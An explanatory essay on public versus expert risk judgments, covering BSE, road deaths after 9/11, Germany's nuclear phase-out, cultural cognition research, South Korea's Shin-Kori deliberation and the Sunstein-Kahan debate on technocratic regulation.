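The British government was wrong about whether BSE, or mad cow disease, endangered the public at all. According to the official BSE Inquiry, the government told people for ten years that there was no evidence BSE could spread to humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996, the health secretary announced that ten young people had caught a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease, probably from BSE.

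The government's first claim could be true while its third was false. Diseases of this kind take years to produce symptoms, so the lack of human cases in the late 1980s was almost no evidence that beef was safe.

By May 1990 there was some evidence of danger, because researchers at Bristol University had found that cats could catch the disease. The Independent reports that Robert Lacey, a professor of clinical microbiology who had once advised the government, then warned people to stop eating beef until half the country's herds had been destroyed. Two days later the agriculture ministry put out a press release headed "British Beef is Safe". People who gave up beef then were ignoring the government's advice, but an expert agreed with them.

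According to the national surveillance unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (NCJDRSU, 2025), annual deaths from vCJD peaked at 28 in 2000 and had fallen to two by 2008. Nisbet puts the total at 178, about one in 320,000 of the British population, so anyone who thought eating beef would probably kill them was also badly wrong. But the total might have been much higher if Britain had not slaughtered more than 4 million cattle, and nobody could have known in 1990 how low it would be. Officials would have been right to call the risk unknown and possibly small.

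### When avoiding a danger costs lives

Avoiding something frightening can also harm people if the alternative is more dangerous. Americans flew less after terrorists crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, and some drove instead. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that the switch to driving led to 1,595 extra road deaths over the next 12 months, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

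Gigerenzer compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for the same month in 1996–2000, plus nine to allow for a slight rise earlier in 2001. Over the year, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so the extra crashes caused about 1,595 deaths (1,505 × 1.06).

Fatal crashes were above the average in all 12 months, by about 125 a month overall, and then returned to normal, as did the amount of driving. In the earlier years, the largest difference from a month's average was typically about 115, so no single month would be convincing, but 12 in a row are hard to attribute to chance. The timing is less convincing, because the excess grew from about 106 crashes a month in late 2001 to 132 a month in the following nine months, while the increase in driving on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long journeys,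 was shrinking.

The size of the estimate depends on the comparison. Gigerenzer first calculated 353 extra deaths for the last three months of 2001, but a calculation based on the trend in road deaths from 2000 to 2001 gave 1,018. A comment, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, asks whether Gigerenzer committed the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. National totals don't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown, and some of the extra crashes could have had another cause, such as stress making people drive less carefully. Gigerenzer acknowledged that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

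Avoiding one kind of transport does not always lead to more deaths on another. After bombs killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train, but road traffic and fatal road accidents fell too. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that Londoners also used the Underground less after the July 2005 bombings.

The Americans who drove could not know whether more hijackings would follow. But Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight. By that estimate, a 600-mile drive was safer only if the attacks had made flying more than 50 times as dangerous as before.

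Germany's decision to close more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima may have led to more deaths than keeping the reactors open would have. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal-fired power stations and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from the higher risk of death from air pollution.

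An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at about $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* gives that version's death toll, along with a pollution cost of $8.7 billion, or about $7.9 million per death. The published cost is lower, so the number of deaths is probably lower too, unless the researchers changed the value they placed on each death.

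Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. This verdict is weaker than the one on BSE because nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. Fewer people would also have died if Germany had been able to replace nuclear power with wind and solar power. Fear after Fukushima was not the only reason for the policy. emLab's *Out of phase* notes that Germany had a long history of opposition to nuclear power.

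### Why the cases don't add up to a score

Counting cases like these won't show which side is usually right, because writers on risk keep returning to the ones where somebody was badly wrong. If officials call a food safe and nobody falls ill, people soon forget that anyone was worried. Suppose experts are right in 90 of 100 disputes, and people remember eight of the ten failures but only eight of the 90 successes. Experts will then seem to be right only half the time. Controlled comparisons of accuracy avoid this problem if researchers choose the questions without knowing who will do better on them.

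A tally of which side was right would also depend on which question is judged in each dispute. In Cumbria, the farmers were right about whether fenced sheep would thrive, but the experts did better on whether any of the caesium came from Chernobyl.

As with the underwriters' estimates, a single event rarely shows that a probability was wrong. British officials called a risk to humans "most unlikely", and unlikely things sometimes happen. Judging how well calibrated officials are would take a large collection of such statements, including the forgotten ones.

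Even a complete record could test only beliefs about facts. Rasmussen's team did not judge whether the risk from reactors was acceptable and left that decision to society. Lewis and colleagues later complained that people had misused the study to settle that question.

Two Germans could accept every figure Jarvis and colleagues give and still disagree about closing the reactors. One might think nothing justifies hundreds of avoidable deaths a year from air pollution, while the other might accept those deaths to avoid even a small chance that everyone in a region would have to leave their homes for decades, as people around Chernobyl did.

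## Does more information bring the public round to the experts' view?

If the public disagrees with experts because it is mistaken, supplying the facts should end the disagreement. Many people who managed hazardous technologies started from this assumption. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) gives an admittedly speculative history of how they learned its limits.

At first, engineers thought they only had to get the numbers right. They saw no need to talk to the public as long as the risks stayed small, so when a risk did become controversial, their earlier silence looked suspicious. They then released the numbers, often just as they had calculated them, and people who distrusted the engineers adjusted the estimates to allow for bias. Next, the engineers explained what the numbers meant, and later they compared the risks with ones that people already accepted.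 These comparisons were unpopular, and Fischhoff thinks the public's objection had some merit, because people can sensibly accept a large risk that brings a large benefit and reject a small one that brings them nothing.

Numbers help people who already know what they want. Fischhoff describes an analysis of neck-artery surgery that calculated how much learning about each side effect would affect a rational patient's decision. Only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference, so doctors should above all make sure that patients understand those few. Numbers help less when people disagree about how much weight to give catastrophes, a question Fischhoff regards as a matter of public policy.

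### Cultural cognition

People may also reject the numbers themselves. According to the theory of cultural cognition, which the Yale law professor Dan Kahan developed with Slovic and others, people tend to form factual beliefs that fit the outlook of their social group. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) explains that people find it easier to believe that behaviour is good for society when they admire it than when they find it repugnant.

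The researchers measure outlooks on two scales adapted from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. One, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, concerns whether authority should depend on social rank. The other, from individualism to communitarianism, concerns whether people should look after themselves or society should look after them. Hierarchical individualists tend to admire business, and accepting that industry is dangerous would mean accepting a reason to restrict it. Egalitarian communitarians tend to blame business for inequality, so they find it easier to believe that industry is dangerous.

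### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test because few people knew anything about it. In polls, those who did know about it liked it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) found in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that 81% of people familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. This difference does not show that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more.

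But the people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet. Learning about nanotechnology can't have reassured them about mad cow disease. More probably, they already worried less about risks in general and were more inclined to read about new technology.

Kahan and colleagues tested the effect of information directly by surveying 1,862 American adults online in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one about its possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in nanoparticles. Everyone then rated the risks against the benefits on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

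| Outlook | Average without the paragraphs | Average with the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information hardly changed the overall average, but it divided people. Without it, egalitarian communitarians liked nanotechnology slightly more than hierarchical individualists did, though the difference could have been chance. With the information, they liked it 0.24 points less than hierarchical individualists did. The difference between the groups therefore shifted by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range.

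That effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. The informed group averaged fewer than 90 people of each outlook, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. Because each person answered only once, the experiment also can't show which individuals would have changed their minds. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Nature Nanotechnology, 2009) reports the experiment.

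In the experiment, two short paragraphs of information did not bring people's views of nanotechnology's risks closer together. The experiment could not test whether information brings people closer to the experts' view, because experts had no settled view of those risks at the time.

### Science literacy and climate change

Climate change is a better test of agreement with experts, because scientists broadly agree that people are causing it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, surveyed 1,540 American adults. They asked how much risk climate change poses, from 0 to 10, and tested people's knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. One question was about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The ball costs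 5 cents, though many people's first thought is 10.)

People who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy were slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09. They should have been more worried if ignorance explained the public's lack of concern. Outlook mattered far more than either score, with egalitarian communitarians rating the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15.

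The gap was also wider among people with higher scores. As scores rose, concern rose among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power widened in the same way. These correlations are tiny, however. Literacy and numeracy accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation in concern among egalitarian communitarians and 1.4% among hierarchical individualists. The failure of knowledge to narrow the gap is more striking than the slight widening.

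Kahan and colleagues suggest that these beliefs may serve people's personal interests. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change may lose friends at work, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither can noticeably change the climate by having the right belief. On this account, people with more knowledge and better reasoning are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it.

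But the survey didn't give anyone new information, so it can't show that learning science causes division. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) offer another explanation. Educated people may be more confident in their opinions, whether or not they know much about the subject, and so take more extreme positions. This would explain why earlier studies also found wider divisions among people who merely thought they knew a lot about science.

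The gap between two groups can widen even when information brings both closer to the experts' view. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another accept a scientific finding, and after a course the figures are 50% and 80%. The gap has grown from 20 points to 30, although more people in both groups now accept the finding. Something like this may happen with education and climate change. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites findings that highly educated people are less likely to reject the scientific consensus, even though political ideology predicts their views on climate most strongly.

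### Which findings have held up?

Several American surveys have linked greater knowledge to wider political division. Drummond and Fischhoff used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, to study six scientific topics. People with greater science literacy were more politically divided over stem cell research, human evolution and climate change, though the climate estimate came from only 141 people. Kahan later gave 2,000 American adults a test of climate science. According to R&D World's *Climate science literacy unrelated to public acceptance of human-caused global warming*, the highest scorers were the most politically divided over whether people are causing warming.

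The pattern depends on the topic. Drummond and Fischhoff found no such widening on genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which were controversial but had not become part of the larger conflict between American political or religious groups. A second experiment on nanotechnology, reported in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), gave mixed results. It compared about 400 people who read opposing arguments with about 400 who read none. The arguments widened the gap between individualists and communitarians by 0.22 on a six-point scale. The gap between hierarchs and egalitarians widened by only 0.06, which could easily be chance, and the gap between liberals and conservatives did not widen at all.

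Kahan's explanation, that capable people use their abilities to protect their group's beliefs, has held up less well than the survey findings. The best-known evidence for it is an experiment on "motivated numeracy" that Kahan, Peters and colleagues published in 2017. Some participants saw invented results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks good at first because 223 is the largest number. Numerate people were better at noticing that the users had done worse. When the same numbers described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, numerate people did much better if the right answer suited their politics.

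Other researchers have had difficulty repeating this. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists five studies from 2020 to 2023 that did not find the effects, the last of which tried to address objections to earlier replications. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* page, from Kahan's research group, argues that an earlier failed replication had too few participants to be informative and reports that the group's own replication succeeded. *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy* (Hutmacher and colleagues, 2021) found half of the predicted pattern. People judged studies of mask mandates in schools according to their existing views of the mandates, but the more numerate people were *less* biased.

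One of the larger tests of the theory, *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024), examined whether people deny human responsibility for climate change because they want to. It found no evidence among 4,000 American adults that this kind of motivated thinking helps to explain climate denial. Stoetzer and Zimmermann planned the study with a journal before collecting the data, which prevented them from changing their hypotheses to fit the results.

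It also seems fairly rare for people to become more extreme after reading balanced evidence. Said, Fischer and Anders (2021), in *Contested science*, measured the beliefs of 354 Americans before and after they read summaries of evidence on both sides. Only 11.9% became more extreme about climate change and 8.76% about nanotechnology. People may have moderated their answers to seem open-minded, which is why Kahan and colleagues preferred to compare separate groups.

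Material that gives each side equal space can also move people away from the experts' view. In Said and colleagues' study, two of the four climate summaries supported human responsibility and two rejected it, although the scientific evidence is far from evenly divided. Average belief in human responsibility fell from 4.36 to 3.26 on a scale from −8 to 8.

### Who supplies the information

In another part of their study, Braman and colleagues showed about 800 people the same arguments about nanotechnology, but attributed them to invented university experts. Each had a photograph and a list of books that revealed the expert's outlook. One had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

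When the egalitarian expert wanted to suspend nanotechnology and the hierarchical expert wanted to continue it, egalitarian and hierarchical participants divided more sharply along the same lines. When the experts swapped positions, egalitarians became more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchs were. In another version, participants were equally likely to see experts of either outlook on each side. Participants still disagreed, but their outlooks no longer predicted which side they took.

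The content of the arguments can't easily explain the swap, because it stayed the same. People may have trusted experts who resembled them, or taken the expert's position as a sign of what others like them believed. Following a trusted source can be reasonable for someone who lacks the time to study toxicology, but participants in this experiment couldn't tell from the books which expert knew more about nanotechnology. People who follow a human or AI adviser because it seems to share their values have no better reason to trust its facts.

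People's associations with a topic can also affect how they respond to evidence. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reports that people were less divided over evidence of climate change after reading about geoengineering, the use of technology to deliberately counteract warming. Hierarchical individualists may find the evidence easier to accept when the proposed remedy is more engineering rather than more regulation. Changing the associations doesn't always help, though. In an experiment that Kahan and Rejeski describe, stressing nanotechnology's use against alarming dangers such as arsenic in groundwater made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier.

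### Ranking the risks at a fictional school

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Fischhoff, tried giving people fuller information and time to discuss it. They invented a middle school and wrote a summary sheet for each of its hazards, which included lightning, food poisoning and school bus accidents. Each sheet gave the expected number of deaths and injuries, the risk to the student in greatest danger, and the most deaths one event could cause. It also described how well scientists understood the hazard and how far students and parents could control it. Participants ranked the hazards alone, discussed them in small groups, and ranked them again.

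Participants first put the hazards in order themselves. They also decided how much each characteristic of a hazard mattered, and the researchers used those weights to calculate a second ranking. If the two rankings agree, people are probably expressing a stable view rather than a passing reaction.

Kara Morgan and colleagues (2001) tested the method with 218 professional risk managers. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent, and the participants mostly agreed about which risks were worse, even where they disagreed about which characteristics mattered. Henry Willis and colleagues (2004) then used a version that included environmental damage with lay people, who ranked ten hazards in a fictional county. Agreement grew during the exercise, though there were only 23 participants. The researchers thought the materials and discussion might have corrected misconceptions and helped people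 clarify their values.

People with different values can agree on a ranking if one hazard is worse in most respects. Suppose they score hazards from 0 to 10 on deaths and on lack of control, and give deaths a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

overall score = *w* × deaths + (1 − *w*) × lack of control

A hazard that scores 8 on deaths and 7 on lack of control will rank above one that scores 3 and 2, however people weight the two factors. But if one hazard scores 8 and 2 and another scores 4 and 7, the first ranks higher only for people who give deaths more than five-ninths of the weight. People who accept all four scores can therefore still disagree about which of these two hazards ranks higher.

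These exercises show that lay people can use technical estimates without ignoring everything else. They are weaker evidence that information brings the public round to the experts' view, because the participants came to agree with each other, not necessarily with specialists. The researchers also didn't give a comparison group sheets that listed only deaths, so the extra characteristics may not have produced the agreement. Participants also had little reason to feel loyal to a side when judging the risks of an imaginary school bus.

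### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, South Koreans faced a politically divisive decision about whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were nearly 30% complete. President Moon Jae-in had promised to move the country away from nuclear power, and the government suspended construction. It then appointed a committee to let citizens deliberate on the question.

The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 of them to reflect the population's age, sex, region and opinions on the reactors. For about a month, participants studied written material and online lectures from both supporters and opponents, then met for three days in October. Of the 500, 471 completed the process. The table shows how opinion changed.

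| Survey | Resume construction | Stop construction | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deliberation | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the final meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final choice without an "undecided" option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Support for the reactors rose by almost 23 points, but the change is smaller if we leave out the undecided. Before the deliberation, 57% of people with an opinion favoured the reactors (36.6 ÷ 64.2), close to the final 59.5%. The main change was that undecided people made up their minds, and opposition grew too. Some participants may have switched sides in both directions, which these totals would not show.

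When asked about nuclear power in general, 53.2% of the participants wanted South Korea to reduce it, up from 39.2% in the first survey, and only 9.7% wanted to expand it, so they had not simply adopted the nuclear industry's view. Some must have wanted to finish these two reactors and still have fewer in the long run. Those positions are consistent, because abandoning half-built reactors, unlike deciding not to plan new ones, wastes money already spent. The vote to resume construction therefore doesn't show that people had come to think nuclear power was safe.

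The government accepted both results and resumed construction. Polls of the general public during those months stayed roughly evenly divided, which suggests that the participants did not merely follow a national change in opinion.

### What remained in dispute

Group loyalty seems to make it harder for people to agree on facts, as the contrast between climate change and genetically modified food suggests. But it can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear power was already a party issue in South Korea and people there still made up their minds after studying it. They heard from both camps, whereas the participants in Braman and colleagues' study became most divided when each side's expert had a recognisable outlook. The South Koreans also had a month, while people in the first nanotechnology experiment spent about ten minutes on the entire survey. The cases differ in too many ways for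 us to tell how much each difference mattered.

If people agree with experts after reading about hazards, what that agreement means depends on what they read. A sheet that lists only deaths can correct a mistake about deaths, but it doesn't help people judge whether those in danger can protect themselves or whether one group bears most of the risk. If people then rank hazards by deaths, they may have learned something, or they may have had nothing else to rank by. The school's sheets avoided some of this problem by including how much control people have over each hazard and the risk to the student in greatest danger.

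Even with more information, Morgan's participants disagreed about how much each characteristic should count, and two fifths of the South Koreans still wanted to abandon the reactors. Some of them may have doubted the engineers' estimates, but others could have accepted every estimate and still thought it wrong to leave radioactive waste to people who will never use the electricity.

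## What should a government do when experts and the public disagree?

Governments often have to act before anyone knows whether the public has the facts wrong or cares about different things than experts do. Sunstein distinguishes two views. Technocrats think regulators should follow the evidence when it conflicts with popular beliefs, and try to correct the public's mistakes. Populists distrust experts and think a democratic government should do what its citizens want. A committee of the US National Research Council proposed involving the people affected while experts are still deciding what to study.

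### Giving experts more authority

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, made a well-known case for giving experts more authority in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Breyer thought that public alarm, the laws Congress passed in response and the agencies' very cautious estimates of risk reinforced one another, so that regulators spent huge sums on tiny dangers and neglected larger ones.

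One of Breyer's examples was a waste site in New Hampshire whose cleanup had come before his court. The site was already mostly clean, and the dispute was over spending another $9.3 million to burn the remaining contaminated soil. The site was a swamp, and no children played there. Even without the burning, children could have eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. With the burning, they could have eaten it on 245 days.

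Breyer proposed a small group of career officials who had worked in several agencies and were protected from political pressure. They would compare hazards across the whole government and move money to where it would do more good. The argument for this is hard to dismiss when budgets are limited, because $9.3 million spent on a swamp can't also pay for reducing radon in houses.

At Breyer's 1994 Supreme Court confirmation hearing, Senator Joseph Biden attacked this way of thinking. In remarks that Sunstein quotes, Biden said that Americans already know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do but still fear reactors more. He said they also know that money spent on intensive care for the elderly could save more children. Biden called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that people would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis.

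This is the value reading, and it depends on people knowing the facts. Someone who knows how many people coal kills and still prefers it to nuclear power has made a choice that a government should take seriously. But Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people often make large mistakes about how common different causes of death are, and someone who has never heard about the deaths from coal has not chosen to accept them.

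Sunstein developed the technocratic view in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argues that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders." He would give more power to politically insulated experts who use cost-benefit analysis. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs already uses such analyses to review agencies' major regulations. Sunstein ran the office from 2009 to 2012.

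Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to take its facts from scientists and its values from the public. Analysts estimate the value of preventing one death from surveys of what people would pay to be slightly safer, or from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. If that value is $9 million, a regulation that prevents 20 deaths a year passes if it costs less than $180 million a year. The $9 million comes from the public, so on this account the experts don't replace the public's values with their own.

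That is the best answer to Biden, but the $9 million may not represent people's values very well. Wages in dangerous jobs reflect the choices of workers who took those jobs, which may be a poor guide to the values of people in a town that never agreed to take a hazard. Survey answers can be unreliable too. In the British survey of car safety, many people offered the same amount for a small reduction in risk as for a larger one. Other people refuse to name a price because they think safety shouldn't be for sale. Analysts usually leave these refusals out, so the people who object most to the method have no influence on its results.

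Scientific uncertainty also limits what experts can settle. If the evidence supports any figure between 2 and 40 deaths a year, and the regulation is worth its cost only if the figure is above 20, someone has to decide how cautious to be. Toxicologists may know best why the range is so wide, but that doesn't qualify them to make this decision for everyone.

### Experts and visions of society

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that Sunstein had ignored cultural cognition. If the fears he calls irrational express people's cultural values, they argued, then handing decisions to experts protects the law from factual mistakes but also separates it from ordinary people's views of a good society.

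Kahan (2005) argued in a blog post, *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, that scientific experts may know more than the public about the size of a risk but have no special competence to decide whether the law should favour an egalitarian or a hierarchical society. Kahan thought many disputes about risk were really about that choice. People with egalitarian outlooks want stricter gun control partly because they dislike what guns stand for, and people with hierarchical outlooks want to restrict drugs partly to mark drug users as deviant. Experts also disagree with each other along these lines, so insulating them from politics would not make their decisions culturally neutral.

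Many of these disputes also divide the public. If half the country fears guns and the other half fears being unable to defend itself, a government can't resolve the dispute by following public opinion. Kahan's argument therefore weakens Sunstein's explanation of public fear more than it weakens the proposal to use experts, because someone still has to decide when the public is divided.

Kahan even offered a defence of that proposal. A liberal state is supposed to avoid endorsing one group's way of life, so a government may act unjustly if it follows public fears that express contempt for another group. Regulators who talk only about costs and benefits may prevent some conflicts between groups by hiding the cultural meaning of their decisions. Kahan was unsure whether people could debate risk in a way that was open about their cultural differences and fair to everyone.

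This defence works only while people don't notice that regulators are making decisions with cultural meaning, and groups that keep losing are likely to notice. They may then distrust the risk estimates, even accurate ones.

Kahan also disagreed with Sunstein about emotion, which Sunstein treats mainly as a mental shortcut that often misleads people. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), Kahan draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgments of value. On this view, someone who feels no grief when a friend dies has failed to appreciate what they have lost, and reading more about the causes of death would not help. A government that shuts emotion out of its decisions therefore loses information about what its citizens value. Kahan adds that education and discussion can change emotions, so a government can take them into account without accepting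 them as they are.

But even if Nussbaum is right, residents can be justly angry with a company that dumped chemicals near them and still overestimate how many cancers the chemicals will cause.

### Values or blunders?

Sunstein replied in the same journal with *Misfearing* (2006), arguing that cultural cognition is mostly a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's time, information and ability to reason. For example, people who can't study a hazard themselves often adopt the beliefs of those around them. This may explain why members of a group share a belief without showing that the belief is true. Sunstein accepted that officials act undemocratically if they neglect people's values, but thought it hardly undemocratic to ignore people's factual errors.

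Sunstein also objected to the evidence. Asking people whether a risk is "serious" mixes a question of fact with a question of value, so a link between people's outlooks and their answers doesn't show that culture shapes their factual beliefs. Sunstein uses speed limits as an example.

Suppose everyone agrees that raising a speed limit would cause 300 more deaths a year. An individualist who cares a lot about freedom on the road might say the risk isn't serious enough to justify the lower limit, while a communitarian might say that it is. A survey of such people would find that their outlook predicted their answers, even though they agreed on the facts.

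This is a good objection to some of the surveys, but it is also a problem for Sunstein. If people who call a risk serious are partly expressing values, officials can't treat their answers as mistakes just because experts would answer differently. The objection therefore weakens both the evidence that culture distorts people's beliefs about facts and the evidence that the public has the facts wrong.

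Another argument by Kahan and colleagues makes Sunstein's rule harder to apply. They thought that people who learned that their outlook had biased their view of the facts would mostly keep the same policy preference, because they would see the outlook itself as a justification. For example, someone who supports gun control because they believe it prevents many deaths might learn that it prevents few, and still support it because they think people shouldn't have to live among armed strangers. So an official who finds a factual error behind a demand for regulation has not shown that the demand is only a mistake.

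Sunstein can reply that this is a prediction about what people would do, and that people sometimes change their minds. A government could test it by giving people the facts and asking them again, as South Korea did with its reactors. It would also have to judge people's remaining reasons. Suppose residents oppose a waste incinerator because they think its smoke causes cancer, and then accept that it doesn't. If they now object that their town already has three incinerators and the richer towns have none, the government should listen. It has much less reason to listen if they only want the owners to lose money.

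The two sides had moved closer together by the end of the exchange. In their rejoinder, Kahan and Slovic said that beliefs that come from cultural cognition should "sometimes" guide the law, and admitted to "a fair measure of ambivalence" about when such beliefs deserve respect in a democracy. They also said that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to think democracy requires respecting these beliefs however wrong they are.

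Both sides therefore accept that a government should respond to its citizens' values and may refuse a demand that depends entirely on a false belief. They disagree about how many public fears depend entirely on false beliefs, and about who should determine which ones do. Sunstein would leave most of that task to experts. Kahan and Slovic think that people genuinely committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss public fears as products of bounded rationality. Kahan wanted procedures that would help people with different outlooks agree on the evidence.

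About ten years later, in *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, Kahan considered the argument about psychology settled because the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most culturally divided. His conclusion is too confident, because other researchers have had trouble repeating the motivated numeracy experiment.

But Kahan's view of whether cultural cognition is good for society had changed considerably. He thought it rational for each person to share their group's beliefs, but that a democracy in which everyone does this will be slow to recognise the dangers it faces. He called this a "tragedy of the science communications commons" and thought society should address it. This later view is closer to Sunstein's than the 2005 review was, because it treats culturally based beliefs about facts more as a problem to solve than as values to respect.

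### Deciding together what to study

Sunstein and Kahan argued mainly about what to do once experts have estimated a risk and the public has reacted. Ten years earlier, a National Research Council committee had argued in *Understanding Risk* (1996) that by then it is often too late. Federal agencies usually treated a description of a risk as a summary they wrote after the scientific work was finished. The committee wanted the people affected to help decide at the beginning what scientists should study, and to stay involved throughout.

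One of its examples was dioxin, a group of toxic chemicals that incinerators can release. In 1994 the EPA completed a $6 million, 2,000-page reassessment of dioxin's dangers, drawing on research that had cost an estimated $1 billion. Scientists still disagreed about how dangerous it was. If the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, one form of dioxin is among the most potent causes of cancer known, but under a different assumption it could be much less dangerous.

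Even an agreed figure for dioxin's cancer risk would have been of limited use in deciding whether to allow a new incinerator, because such a plant releases many other chemicals and cancer is only one of the possible harms. People nearby might also want to know whether their health made them unusually vulnerable, what would happen to the value of their houses, or why a town with several toxic sites should get another. An agency has to address the questions that matter to the decision and the people it affects, which the committee called getting "the right science", as well as do the science accurately.

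The committee found the same problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to bury highly radioactive waste. Expensive government studies of whether the waste would leak persuaded many technical experts that the site might be acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced. Their state had no nuclear power plants and had already hosted the country's nuclear weapons tests, so they asked why it should take the waste as well. The government also had no convincing case that the country needed a permanent site soon, since regulators considered surface storage safe for decades. More accurate estimates of leakage would not have answered either objection.

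Officials ran test burns at a new hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, to reduce uncertainty about its emissions, but the tests made the controversy worse. Some neighbours feared that by the time the tests were finished, the owners would have invested so much that the government could no longer refuse permission, whatever the results. Others thought the incinerator would encourage companies to produce more hazardous waste. The risk assessments covered neither concern, although people could have raised both before construction began.

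This approach could help officials apply Sunstein's rule, because they would learn what people value by asking them instead of inferring it from wages. It could also expose factual mistakes earlier. But people can bring mistaken fears to a planning meeting, and an agency might spend millions studying a danger that scientists already have good reason to think is negligible. The people who come to meetings may not represent everyone affected, and those who lose the argument about what to study may be no happier than before. When California involved a wide range of citizens in ranking its environmental risks, a committee on environmental justice persuaded the project to pay more attention to who bears each risk, which pleased some people and dismayed others.

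The evidence that the approach works is also weak. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the examples, and that success had no clear definition. In one of the more encouraging examples, a project on managing water in Florida's Everglades, more than 100 natural and social scientists developed policy options that nobody had considered before. Because the options came from scientists, the project is better evidence for asking a broader question than for involving the public.

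The committee did not recommend a long public process for every hazard. People generally trust the institutions responsible for the safety of cars, aircraft and medicines, even though few understand the technology. The committee was mainly concerned with a small number of important decisions where people were likely to disagree about the science, fairness or basic goals. Even for these decisions, the process doesn't determine what to do if people still disagree at the end, so someone in government has to decide.

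### Putting control and dread into numbers

Governments have sometimes tried to include the public's concerns in cost-benefit analysis itself, by giving some deaths more weight than others. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) limited arsenic in drinking water to 10 micrograms per litre, while setting a health goal of zero that nobody can enforce. When it estimated the benefits of the limit, the agency valued each death prevented at about $6.1 million. In a supplementary calculation, it added 7% because people don't choose to have arsenic in their water and can't easily control how much they drink:

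$6.1 million × 1.07 ≈ $6.5 million

The agency kept this out of its main estimate. Its outside scientific advisers had told it in 2000 that the available research did not justify such adjustments.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, made a much larger adjustment than the American agency, and made it for a dreaded disease rather than for lack of control. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it valued preventing a death at about £1 million, but doubled that figure for deaths from cancer because it had concluded that cancer was the only cause of death people would pay extra to avoid.

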